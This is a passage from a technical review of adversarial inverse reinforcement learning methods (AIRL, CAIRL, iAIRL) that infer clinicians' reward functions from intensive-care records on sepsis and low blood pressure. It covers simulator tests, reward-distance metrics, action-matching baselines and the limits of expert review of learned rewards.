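Block length determines which effects a model can link to which treatments. Chang and colleagues chose two hours because they expected fluids and vasopressors to work within that time. They warn that slower treatments would need longer blocks or predictions several blocks ahead. Long blocks can also reverse cause and effect. A patient's blood pressure might fall from 65 to 50, then recover to 65 after a nurse starts a vasopressor. If the block records the average pressure and the total dose, it will show a drug given at a pressure of about 60, an average that already includes the drug's effect.

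The 30-minute blocks in iAIRL reduce this problem, but many of them contain no new laboratory result. Shorter blocks also discount later outcomes more heavily for the same discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an outcome three days ahead counts for 70% of its value in two-hour blocks and 24% in half-hour blocks. Two studies with the same γ can therefore weight future outcomes very differently if their block lengths differ.

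CAIRL fills each gap with the last recorded value. If a lactate of 4.1 is eight hours old, the patient's current lactate may be much lower, and the clinician may have good reason to think so. CAIRL and iAIRL therefore both add flags that distinguish new measurements from old ones. These flags are informative because staff order tests when they are worried. But the flags depend on staff behaviour as well as the patient's condition, so a transition model that includes them has to predict when someone will order a test. Both methods leave the flags out of the reward, which avoids giving patients a higher reward simply for having been tested.

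### How the end of a stay can bias the reward

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the implicit zero reward after an episode ends can bias the generator. The bias can favor or discourage ending an episode, depending on the rewards before the end. GAIL's reward is always positive, so ending an episode means giving up reward.

Their three-state example translates easily to a hospital, where clinicians move a patient from "unwell" to "improving" and then to discharge. With a well-trained discriminator, the first step earns 0.69 and the second earns 1.10, for a discounted total of 1.78 when γ = 0.99. A generator could instead let the improving patient relapse once, earning about zero for that step, and then repeat the recovery for a higher total of 2.44. In a robot-arm test, GAIL's reward failed completely to reproduce quick, successful movements, even with 600 human demonstrations.

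An alternative reward, log D, is always negative, so it encourages the generator to finish early. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the generator's decisions. In a simulator where patients can die, the generator could then learn to prefer fatal treatments. If D is 0.1, each block earns −2.2, so twenty more blocks would earn −44, while a treatment that killed the simulated patient immediately would earn zero from then on.

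They solve this by adding an artificial state after the end of every episode, marking it with an extra input, and letting the discriminator learn its reward as it does for any other state. A hospital version would need separate states for discharge and death, because a single state would give both the same reward. It would also need a transition model that predicts discharge and death. Both are difficult to predict from vital signs, particularly since a death may follow a decision to withdraw treatment.

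The end of the stay also affects the claim that AIRL recovers a reward up to a constant. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez write that adding 1 to every reward would not change any decisions, which is true if every stay has the same length or continues forever. But suppose one treatment leads to discharge after 10 blocks and another after 20, and each block earns −0.2. The faster treatment is better because its total is −2 rather than −4. If we add 1 to the reward for every block, the totals become 8 and 16, and the slower treatment is better. Unless something fixes the reward for leaving, we cannot tell from the records whether clinicians want patients to go home sooner.

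CAIRL's data also include records that end while the patient is still in intensive care, because Chang and colleagues cut off every stay at 72 hours. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of the stay, it will evaluate a decision at hour 70 only by the following two hours. A large dose of fluid that raises blood pressure in those two hours but causes fluid to build up in the lungs overnight will then count as a success.

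## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers write the reward themselves, compute an expert policy from it, and give the algorithm only the expert's decisions. They can then compare the reward the algorithm infers with the one they wrote. No hospital dataset allows this comparison, so simulations provide the only direct evidence that AIRL can recover a reward.

### AIRL's first tests

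In 2017, Fu and colleagues began with small problems that had 16 states and 4 actions. They drew the transition probabilities at random and gave a reward of 1 for any action in state 0 and nothing elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward, g(s), recovered this reward up to a constant. With g(s, a), which can also depend on the action, it returned a shaped version of the advantage instead. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on both rewards. The policies trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

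Random transitions make the reward easier to identify than it would be with real treatments, whose effects differ less. Under the criterion of Cao and colleagues, identifiability depends on which ways of scoring the states give all four actions the same average next score in every state. This gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown scores, and with random transitions almost nothing but a constant score satisfies them all.

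The best-known test uses a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The altered ant had to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. A policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. It still did better than a GAIL policy copied from the demonstrations, which had been nearly optimal for the healthy ant but scored −58.8 when transferred unchanged.

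Restricting the reward to g(s) can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. A version of AIRL that recovers rewards better can therefore do worse at matching the expert, which is the main test available with hospital records.

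EconIRL's *AIRL*, the documentation of a software package for inverse reinforcement learning, reports a later test. The test also used 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward, and it supplied the true transition probabilities. From 24,000 decisions, AIRL learned a policy with an error of 0.006 in its action probabilities and a reward with a normalised error of about 0.10. EconIRL also reports small losses when the environment changes, but it kept the learned policy fixed when measuring them, so they do not test whether the reward transfers.

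### A sepsis simulator with 1,440 states

Chang and colleagues tested CAIRL on a simple model of sepsis that Michael Oberst and David Sontag published in 2019. Heart rate and systolic pressure each have three levels, oxygen has two and glucose has five. Antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation are each on or off, and the patient either has diabetes or does not. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2³ × 2 = 1,440 states. At each of up to 20 steps, the clinician chooses one of the eight combinations of treatments.

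Chang and colleagues defined two true rewards. Both score the patient's next state by adding up one number per vital sign. The first has the same additive form as CAIRL's reward, and the second is linear.

| Vital sign | Levels | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | low, normal, high | −0.8, 0, −1 | −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 |
| Systolic pressure | low, normal, high | −1.2, 0, −0.6 | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 |
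| Oxygen | low, normal | −1, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Glucose | five, from lowest to highest | −0.8, −0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

The additive reward resembles a clinical goal, since normal values score best. The linear reward gives its highest score to a slow heart rate, low blood pressure and very high glucose. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) sets out the simulator's standard rules, under which a patient with three abnormal vital signs dies, so the combination that scores highest under the linear reward is fatal. Chang and colleagues accept that their rewards may not be clinically meaningful, but testing whether a method can recover a known reward doesn't require that.

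They computed the best policy for each reward exactly and generated 5,000 trajectories from it for training and testing. They also added a measurement that was pure noise to make the task harder.

In other ways the test was easier than a hospital study. CAIRL used the simulator's true dynamics as its transition model, so it did not have to learn how patients respond to treatment. The program also solved for the generator's best policy exactly after every 20 discriminator updates, whereas in a hospital study the generator has to learn by trial and error. The true reward was a function of the next state, like CAIRL's reward but unlike ordinary AIRL's. The simulations therefore tested only the reward-learning step, under conditions that suit CAIRL.

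### Putting two rewards on the same scale

Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, usually leaves the best policy unchanged. Before comparing a learned reward with the true one, Chang and colleagues therefore shift both to an average of zero and choose the multiplier a that brings them closest together:

distance = the smallest possible value of Σ c(v) × |f_true(v) − a × f_learned(v)|

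The sum covers every level v of every vital sign, and c(v) depends on how often that level occurs in the expert's data. The multiplier must be positive, because a negative one would make a reversed reward count as a perfect match.

Because of the weights c(v), errors about rare conditions add little to the distance. If systolic pressure is low in 2% of the expert's steps and normal in the rest, a flat learned curve misses the −1.2 for low pressure, yet its average error is only about 0.05. A good expert rarely lets pressure fall, so the distance is least sensitive to mistakes about the states that clinicians work hardest to avoid.

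Under this formula, no learned reward can have a larger distance than a flat one, because setting a to zero makes any learned reward flat. The flat reward's distance is therefore a reference point for the distances below. The true reward here is the additive one. The neural networks have no distance because they have no separate curves to compare.

| Model of the reward | Return, γ = 0.9 | Distance, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 | Distance, γ = 0.5 |
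|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (the expert) | −0.883 | 0 | −0.356 | 0 |
| Additive CAIRL | −0.894 | 0.282 | −0.357 | 0.345 |
| Additive AIRL | −0.931 | 0.358 | −0.357 | 0.421 |
| Neural-network CAIRL | −0.947 | – | −0.357 | – |
| Neural-network AIRL | −0.919 | – | −0.362 | – |
| Linear CAIRL | −6.449 | 0.471 | −1.003 | 0.547 |

With γ = 0.9, the additive CAIRL model earned almost as much as the expert and came closest to the true reward. It was also the only model whose learned reward was highest at the middle glucose level. The linear model's curves were nearly flat, so its distance from the true reward, 0.471, is roughly the error of a flat reward. Additive CAIRL removed only about 40% of that error, and additive AIRL about 24%. Scoring the next state did not always improve the policy, since the neural network earned less with CAIRL than with AIRL.

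### Good decisions from the wrong reward

With γ = 0.5, three of the learned rewards produced policies within 0.001 of the expert's return. Two of these rewards had measurable distances from the true reward, 0.345 and 0.421, both larger than at γ = 0.9. If Chang and colleagues had measured only the returns, as researchers do when they don't know the true reward, they would have concluded that all three methods had succeeded and that the shorter horizon made the problem easier.

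The returns are so similar because a policy only needs the right treatment to have the highest value. Suppose a drug brings a low systolic pressure back to normal but raises the heart rate from normal to high. Under the true additive reward, the drug gains 1.2 and loses 1.0, so the expert gives it. A learned reward that penalises a fast heart by only 0.1 leads to the same choice. The two rewards lead to different choices for a drug that corrects a fast heart but pushes systolic pressure from normal to high. Its true value is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, but its learned value is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. If the simulator has no such drug, this error doesn't lower the policy's return there.

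A low discount factor makes mistakes in the learned reward more likely. An effect three steps later counts for 73% of its value with γ = 0.9 but only 12.5% with γ = 0.5. At the lower value, slow effects therefore have little influence on the expert's decisions, and the decisions contain little evidence about them. This may explain the results with the linear true reward. At γ = 0.9, linear CAIRL recovered it almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.016. At γ = 0.5, it earned nearly as much reward as the expert (0.343 against 0.345) but learned the wrong direction for glucose. None of the three treatments is aimed at glucose. If a hospital added insulin, a policy trained on the learned reward would use it to lower glucose when raising glucose would increase the true reward.

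The way Chang and colleagues produced the expert probably made the problem worse. According to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the imitation software library, the expert's policy must be stochastic, so that it sometimes chooses differently in the same state. An exactly optimal policy normally picks the same treatment every time. AIRL's ideal f is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing a treatment, which is minus infinity for a treatment the expert never gives. The decisions then show which treatment is best but not by how much. Real clinicians vary more, which helps AIRL if the variation reflects how close the options were but misleads it if the variation reflects different habits.

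### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Chang and colleagues' distance ignores differences of a constant or of scale between rewards, but not differences due to shaping terms, which also leave the best policy unchanged. This matters little for their simple rewards, which leave little room for shaping, but it can matter a great deal for more flexible ones. In the earlier blood pressure example, the true reward was 1 for every block that started with normal pressure, and giving normal pressure a potential of 10 produced an equivalent reward. The two rewards lead to identical care, but their correlation across the four kinds of block is −0.71.

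Adam Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to deal with this. It first converts each reward into a standard form that is the same for every shaped version. When the reward depends only on the states at the start and end of a block, the conversion is

C(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for blocks that start in s, and M is the average over all blocks. If all four kinds of block have equal weight, every row of the blood pressure table becomes 0.45 for a block that ends with normal pressure and −0.45 for one that ends with low pressure. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

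EPIC does not remove the other harmless change, moving reward between a treatment's possible outcomes without altering the average. STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances from Joar Skalse and colleagues, removes both by using the environment's actual transition probabilities. A STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much return a policy could lose, in the worst case, because its reward is wrong. These properties hold only for the environment whose probabilities were used. Two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in one hospital may still lead to different care in another where patients respond differently to treatment.

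A large raw error in the learned reward can also be harmless. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compared non-adversarial methods in a 128-state version of the same sepsis simulator. Each method learned a reward in one version of the simulator, and a policy was then trained on that reward in another, where patients responded differently. Two of the methods had squared reward errors of 4.76 and 18.62, yet both policies fell short of the best possible return by 0.168.

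Hao and colleagues trace the gap to the no-treatment option, the baseline against which both methods measure every other reward. One method estimated this baseline much less accurately than the other. An error in it shifts the rewards of the other seven treatments in a state equally and so preserves their order, which may be why the policies did equally well. Researchers who know the true reward should therefore report both a distance between the true and recovered rewards and the return a new policy earns after the environment has changed.

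### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

The simulator used for CAIRL is a simplified model of sepsis that was not fitted to patient data. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a more realistic environment, *ICU-Sepsis*, from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. It follows the AI Clinician's design, with 25 treatments and 716 states, three of which represent death, survival and the end of the episode. The reward is 1 for surviving 90 days and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a policy's expected return is the patient's chance of survival.

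| Policy | Average return | Average blocks per stay |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.78 | 9.45 |
| Clinicians' policy, simulated | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| Best possible policy | 0.88 | 10.99 |
| The records themselves | 0.77 | 13.27 |

Random treatment does as well as the clinicians because of how Choudhary and colleagues handle rare treatments. They estimate a treatment's effect in a given state only if clinicians gave it there more than 20 times, and assign every other treatment the average effect of those that meet this threshold. If clinicians almost never withheld vasopressors in some state, a policy that withholds them there gets the average effect of the treatments clinicians commonly gave. The benchmark therefore cannot capture any harm from the treatments that clinicians avoid most carefully. Simulated stays under the clinicians' policy are also about 30% shorter than the real ones,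 so the model does not fully reproduce the records even under the same policy.

No one seems to have published results for IRL on ICU-Sepsis. EconIRL packages the benchmark for this purpose, with simulated trajectories from the clinicians' policy, but marks the dataset as having no ground truth. The survival reward is known, but it did not produce the clinicians' decisions, since their policy falls ten percentage points short of the best one. The rule for rare treatments would also be a problem. Under a state-only reward, an excluded treatment has the average Q of the permitted ones, so the maximum entropy model predicts that clinicians give it about as often as a typical permitted treatment, although they gave it at most 20 times.

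Researchers could create a fair test by computing a near-optimal stochastic policy for the survival reward and using its simulated decisions as the demonstrations. Because survival and death are explicit states, the test would also show whether a method can recover a reward for how the stay ends. Neither of Chang and colleagues' rewards included such a term. The test would take a lot of computation, since proximal policy optimisation, a common choice for AIRL's generator, needed about 387,000 simulated stays to settle at a survival rate of 0.86 even when given the true reward. MedGym, the environment from *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*, could support a similar test with continuous doses and a known reward based on the SOFA score.

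Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from their benchmark. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the benchmark to test methods of estimating a policy's value, and likewise describes its evaluation as semi-synthetic and not a test of treatment effectiveness.

### What a simulated clinician leaves out

A simulated expert has one reward and pursues it competently, and the researcher usually records everything the expert knows. A high score therefore shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but is not evidence that they hold for intensive care staff.

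In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may assign B the higher reward for every patient and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

Researchers can simulate this problem by hiding information from the algorithm. Chang and colleagues included the sepsis simulator's diabetes indicator in the state, but *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* hides it, so that treatment and prognosis depend on a variable missing from the data. Benac and colleagues hid information in simulated tasks and calculated the smallest patient-by-patient adjustments to the reward that would make the decisions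 look nearly optimal. The adjustments grew in proportion to how much was missing. Researchers could therefore treat large adjustments as a sign that a hospital dataset may lack important information, but the method assumes that the clinicians were acting well, and it cannot recover what is missing.

The CAIRL simulations also left out the intensivist's wish to keep the vasopressor dose low. In the simulator, the drug is either on or off, and neither true reward penalizes its use. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* tested AIRL on a reward that depended on the action, and the state-only version failed every check, as expected from theory.

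## Low blood pressure studies in intensive care records

The two groups that applied AIRL to low blood pressure had no true reward to compare theirs with. They checked their rewards by measuring how often the resulting policy chose the clinician's treatment and by comparing the rewards with medical opinion about which conditions are healthy.

### iAIRL's patients and its match with their clinicians

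Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez took 16,502 patients over 15 from MIMIC-III, excluding anyone with less than 6 or more than 360 hours of data. Their criteria do not include low blood pressure, so the group probably includes many people who never needed treatment for it. They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing. For each half-hour block of those patients' stays, they checked whether the clinician gave the treatment with the highest learned Q out of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Action matching is the share of blocks in which the two treatments agree.

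The starting cloned policy matched 73.69% of the clinicians' decisions. After adversarial training, agreement fell to 71.08% when the reward was an ordinary neural network (batch AIRL) and to 64.43% when it was a decision tree on five measurements (iAIRL). Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consider the tree's additional drop small. It amounts to about one more mismatch in every 15 blocks.

In many of the mismatches, the policy was off by only one level for one of the two treatments. Most of the errors came at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that the tree uses too few measurements and ranges to describe the extreme situations in which clinicians give such doses. The fit is therefore worst for some of the sickest patients.

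They also fitted an ordinary decision tree with 243 leaves to batch AIRL's neural-network reward, to check whether the reward was simpler than it looked. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tree's root-mean-square error was 0.8, and they concluded that the reward was too irregular to summarise. That error is surprisingly large, because guessing zero every time would give an error of 0.58 if the rewards were spread evenly over the scale. Either the network's rewards cluster near the two extremes or the tree was a poor fit for some other reason.

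### What the intensivist accepted and doubted

About 73 of iAIRL's 243 combinations of ranges had a reward clearly different from zero. The lowest reward went to patients with low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate, whose lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) were in their middle ranges. The highest rewards went to patients with normal or high blood pressure, good urine output, and a stable heart rate and lactate.

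Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed these rewards to one practising intensivist. He accepted the upper range for blood pressure, and the range for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The lower boundary for mean pressure, near 47 mm Hg, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might make sense as a level to avoid, since a clinician might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47.

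That explanation fits how rewards work. A boundary in the reward marks where a patient's condition becomes worse, and a policy can start treatment well above it because Q includes future rewards. But the tree's reward barely changes within a range, so a policy trained on it would gain little from raising a pressure of 50 to 55, apart from a lower risk of falling below 47, even though both pressures are below the guideline's initial target of 65 in septic shock.

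The boundaries for heart rate, lactate and creatinine differed from the intensivist's. He suggested that fluids and vasopressors mainly target blood pressure and urine output, so the signal for the other measurements would be weaker. The direction of each effect still agreed with his idea of better health.

He objected to some of the intermediate rewards, which penalised creatinine more than blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors do little to change creatinine, so he expected blood pressure to carry more weight. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez reply that the policy does not perfectly match what clinicians do, so parts of the reward may be wrong.

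Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's repeated runs support this caution. The combinations with rewards near +1 or −1 were similar from run to run, but the order of the small and intermediate rewards changed, so the creatinine result may be noise. Any intensivist could have predicted the stable part of the reward, which penalises low blood pressure combined with low urine output and a fast heart rate. But they also hoped to expose forgotten goals and to weigh one goal against another, and the intermediate rewards matter most for those purposes.

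Stable results across repeated runs are also limited evidence of accuracy. If the runs use the same records and the same method of simulating patients, an error in either can recur every time.

### CAIRL's nearly equal scores

Chang and colleagues used 9,404 MIMIC-III stays in which an adult received at least two treatments in the first 72 hours. They split each stay into two-hour blocks, giving up to 35 decisions per stay. Each decision is a choice among 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They repeated the experiment on five different divisions of the data, and the ± figures below are standard deviations.

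| Form of the reward | AIRL, scoring the current state | CAIRL, scoring the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.1% ± 0.4 | 74.8% ± 0.4 |
| Additive curves | 74.2% ± 0.9 | 74.7% ± 0.3 |
| Neural network | 73.8% ± 0.5 | 74.4% ± 0.4 |

Behaviour cloning matched 72.0% ± 1.0, and all six versions did better. Both of iAIRL's policies, by contrast, did worse than behaviour cloning in their own study. Using the readable additive reward instead of the neural network did not reduce accuracy. The raw scores of the two studies are not comparable because the studies used different patients, block lengths and numbers of possible actions.

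The additive version of CAIRL improves on cloning by about 2.7 percentage points. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the cloning penalty and early stopping could account for this gain. Both techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, which could improve its predictions for new patients even if the reward were wrong.

### The learned curves and clinical ranges

Chang and colleagues compared their additive curves with lists of normal ranges, taken mostly from medical websites, and with two rewards from *POPCORN* (2020), a reinforcement learning study of similar patients. A critical care physician helped design the blood pressure reward in that study. The table shows some of the results, with the linear version of CAIRL for comparison.

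| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward | Normal range used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (mm Hg) | Rises above 65, falls above 100 | Rises slightly with pressure | 70–100 |
| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Low for low pressure, still high near 200 | Falls as pressure rises | 90–180 |
| Lactate | Drops sharply above 2, then falls slowly | Rises with lactate | 0–2 |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood (mm Hg) | High below 80, drops just above 100 | Opposite trend | 75–100 |
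| Heart rate | Higher for slower rates, even at 20 | Higher for slower rates | 40–100 |

The additive curve for mean pressure is the most convincing, because the treatments are meant to raise blood pressure. Its rise around 65 agrees with *POPCORN*'s reward, which reaches its maximum there and stays at that level for higher pressures. Only the list of normal ranges therefore supports the curve's fall above 100. The physician-designed reward also allows a somewhat lower pressure in patients who are producing enough urine. An additive model cannot represent that exception, although iAIRL's tree could.

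Other parts of the curves are implausible, such as the high rewards for a heart rate of 20 and a systolic pressure of 200. Chang and colleagues attribute the high reward at 200 to their tree-based model, which tends to stay flat at the ends of a curve. The oxygen curve drops just above 100, which fits evidence that too much oxygen is harmful. But it also gives a high reward to levels below 80, which they call another likely artefact.

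Some of these curves have little evidence behind them. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) reports that, in a similar group of patients, 91.9% of hours had a new mean pressure reading, but only 5.2% had a new lactate result and 8.3% a new blood oxygen result. At that rate, at most about a tenth of two-hour blocks would contain a new lactate result. In the rest, CAIRL carries the old value forward, so the recorded "next" lactate matches the previous one whatever the clinician did.

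A learned reward can also agree with a clinical threshold partly by coincidence. Lactate has a threshold of 2 in the normal ranges, and the median in Futoma and colleagues' patients was 1.9. The reward for white blood cell count declines above 10, and the median was 10.5. The reward for the percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes drops above 50, which was also the median. A tree-based model may place a step near the median partly because it has the most data on both sides there.

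### Opposite rewards from equally good matches

The linear reward matched clinicians about as well as the additive one (74.8% against 74.7%), but the two differed in direction on most of the 16 measurements that Chang and colleagues discuss. Read literally, the linear reward implies that clinicians want patients to have higher lactate, lower systolic pressure, less urine and less consciousness. Chang and colleagues think that a straight line cannot represent goals such as keeping a measurement in a middle range, so the model compensates by reversing the signs of other, correlated measurements.

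The policies were also very different. The linear policy prescribed only fluids and ignored vasopressors. If it never gave a vasopressor, it was wrong in every block where a clinician did, so it could reach 74.8% only if clinicians withheld vasopressors in at least that share of blocks. The additive policy used both treatments, but more often and at higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that their transition model may need a larger dose before its predictions change. That would happen if confounding had hidden part of the drugs' effect.

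Theory predicts this ambiguity, and here it appears in real records. Chang and colleagues reasonably prefer the additive reward because it makes more medical sense. The training did not force the curves to agree with clinical ranges, so their agreement on many measurements is some evidence in its favour. But if researchers accept every familiar curve as a finding and dismiss every strange one as an artefact, they can never learn from the method that clinicians are doing something unexpected.

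### Action matching when most blocks have no treatment

In *POPCORN*'s data, clinicians gave no treatment at roughly 85% of hourly time points. Futoma and colleagues studied a group of the same size, chosen by nearly the same rules. They report vasopressors in about 18% of hours and fluids in about 6%, so between 76% and 82% of hours had neither. A program that always chose "no treatment" would therefore match between 76% and 85% of these decisions, which is higher than any score in the two AIRL studies.

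The comparison is not quite fair, because a longer block is more likely to contain a treatment. If vasopressors run for many hours at a time and doses of fluid are isolated, Futoma and colleagues' figures for two-hour blocks would be about 18% for vasopressors and 11% for fluids, and always predicting "no treatment" would match about 70% of decisions. CAIRL's patients all had at least two treatments, which would lower that 70% somewhat. On this rough estimate, the clone's 72.0% and CAIRL's 74.7% are only a few points better than always predicting "no treatment".

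The share of untreated blocks is harder to estimate for iAIRL, although Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez describe the distribution of actions as "hugely imbalanced". A well-trained clone should do at least as well as always choosing the most common action, so that action probably accounts for no more than about 74% of their blocks. If it accounts for more than 64.43%, doing nothing would beat iAIRL. Both studies would be easier to judge if they reported this baseline.

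Benac and colleagues studied 1,684 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV in which mean blood pressure fell to 65 mmHg or below. The possible actions were no treatment, a vasopressor, fluid or both. A non-adversarial IRL method given only the number of hours elapsed matched 54.79% of decisions. Adding 14 clinical measurements, including blood pressure and lactate, raised this to 63.22%.

Adding patient-by-patient adjustments to the reward raised the match to 89.41% with all the measurements and 90.21% with only the time. A method with no information about blood pressure could match nine decisions in ten because it fitted the adjustments to the decisions themselves. The adjustments were larger without the measurements, averaging 13.66 compared with 5.63 with them. The decisions also seemed to depend on something outside the recorded measurements, such as what staff saw at the bedside or which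 clinician was on duty.

A policy can match clinicians' decisions more often and still be less useful. Suppose clinicians treat in 24 of 100 blocks. A policy that never treats matches them in the other 76. A second policy chooses the same treatment as the clinicians in 12 of the 24 treated blocks but also treats in 14 of the 76 untreated blocks, so it matches them in 62 + 12 = 74. It scores lower although it has learned something about when to treat. Averaging the match rates for treated and untreated blocks gives the first policy 50% and the second 66%.

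Another option is to test policies only where clinicians disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, searched 102,844 time points and found 19 groups of similar patients who had received different treatments. They used these groups, which they call decision regions, to make recommendations. The regions would also make a harder test for a learned reward, because doing nothing would no longer be right most of the time.

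Action matching also ignores how strongly a policy prefers its first choice. In the earlier example, clinicians give a vasopressor 80% of the time, which implies a gap in Q of 1.39. The gap is 0.04 for a policy that gives the drug 51% of the time and 4.60 for one that gives it 99% of the time. All three policies choose the vasopressor most often, so they get the same score, even though AIRL infers the size of its rewards from these probabilities. Scoring a policy by the probability it assigns to each recorded decision would be more sensitive to errors in those probabilities.

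We also shouldn't expect a score near 100%. If clinicians give the drug 80% of the time in some patient state, a policy that always picks the same treatment there can match at most 80% of their decisions. We therefore can't tell from a score of 75% alone whether a policy is close to the best possible or barely better than doing nothing.

Finally, action matching tests a policy only in the states patients reach under clinicians' treatment. Chang and colleagues note that a policy that determined treatment for the whole stay would lead patients into different states, where its choices could be much worse.

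### How much the cloned policy contributes

Chang and colleagues removed parts of additive CAIRL one at a time and measured the effect on action matching.

| Version | Decisions matched |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 74.7% ± 0.3 |
| Without the cloning penalty | 12.9% ± 3.0 |
| Without the shaping term | 74.5% ± 0.4 |
| Without label smoothing | 74.6% ± 0.3 |
| Without noise on the measurements | 74.4% ± 0.3 |

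Without the penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, the match with clinicians' decisions fell sharply, to 12.9%. Picking one of the 16 treatments at random would match about 6%, and doing nothing would match far more than 12.9%. The adversarial part of the method could not find the clinicians' policy by itself.

The final reward may still have value even though the runs without the penalty failed. Without the penalty, the discriminator has to learn from unrealistic patients produced by an untrained generator, so the reward in those runs may be much worse than the reward in the complete method. In the complete method, a good reward, slow learning or early stopping could keep the policy close to the clinicians after the penalty has faded.

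Researchers could separate these explanations by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy that starts from random choices and has no cloning penalty. If the new policy also behaved like the clinicians, the reward would explain the similarity. A failure would be harder to interpret because the transition model could also be the cause.

In theory, the shaping term lets AIRL separate a reward from its long-run consequences. Removing it lowered action matching by only 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation. A policy can match clinicians equally well with or without that separation, so action matching gives almost no information about whether the separation worked.

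### Whether clinicians can catch a wrong reward

If matching is not enough to separate good rewards from bad ones, clinicians have to judge them. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez argue that expert review protects against "catastrophic outputs" and that a person will notice when part of a reward is not sensible. Chang and colleagues also want experts to be able to audit and change a reward. Their comparison supports this, since the linear reward had one of the best scores and only its readable form showed that it favoured high lactate.

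However, people may approve a reward because it looks familiar. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed one intensivist one set of rewards, knowing that it came from clinicians' decisions. The boundary of 47 surprised him, but he found a reason it might be right, and he did the same for the three measurements whose ranges differed from his own. His reasons may be correct, but an expert can probably find reasons for many wrong boundaries too. He said that the results made him more confident in choosing a reward, which is a risk if he approved them too easily.

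In a stricter review, several intensivists would first write down what they expect. They would then see the real reward mixed with unlabeled others, including some with deliberately reversed signs and some from other runs. If they could not pick out the altered ones, their approval of the real one would be weak evidence for it.

Zhang and colleagues give a better idea of what inspection can catch, although their clinicians reviewed recommended treatments rather than rewards, and the rewards were written by hand. For the patients with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. In another group, the policies recommended both fluids and a vasopressor for patients who had already received large amounts of both. Clinicians might hold back in such cases for fear of fluid entering the lungs. Feedback from clinicians also led the team to add measurements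 and to concentrate on patients with a mean pressure below 65. The team thought the advice to withhold treatment might reflect cases in which nothing would have helped, and recommended further discussion.

CAIRL's reward curve for blood urea nitrogen, another waste product that rises when the kidneys work poorly, seems to have been compared with a normal range in the wrong unit. Chang and colleagues report that the reward drops sharply around 8, and they count this as agreement with a normal range of 2.1 to 8.5. According to the Mayo Clinic, that range is in millimoles per litre, which is about 6 to 24 in the American unit, milligrams per decilitre. The median among Futoma and colleagues' patients, who came from the same Boston hospital, was 21, which makes sense only in the American unit. In that unit, a drop at 8 is near the bottom of the normal range, so the reward penalises many people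 with normal results.

The urine output limit has a similar problem. Chang and colleagues set the lower limit at 400 mL, the usual threshold for a whole day, but the median in Futoma and colleagues' data was 75 mL in an hour.

The urea curve looked right to the people who checked it even though it was wrong, which shows the danger of relying on familiarity. But Chang and colleagues published the curve and the range in readable form, so other people can find the error. A neural-network reward could contain the same fault, and its 74.4% match would not reveal it.

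## Studies that separate good care from bad, or compare groups of patients

iAIRL and CAIRL learn from every patient in their datasets, including those who received poor care. Their statistical model allows for random slips, but it interprets a mistake that staff make regularly as something they want. Several research groups have therefore tried to separate good decisions from bad ones. To do so they need some sign of quality in the records, such as the patient's survival, better measurements a few hours later, or agreement with what other clinicians do.

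### Copying the treatment of survivors

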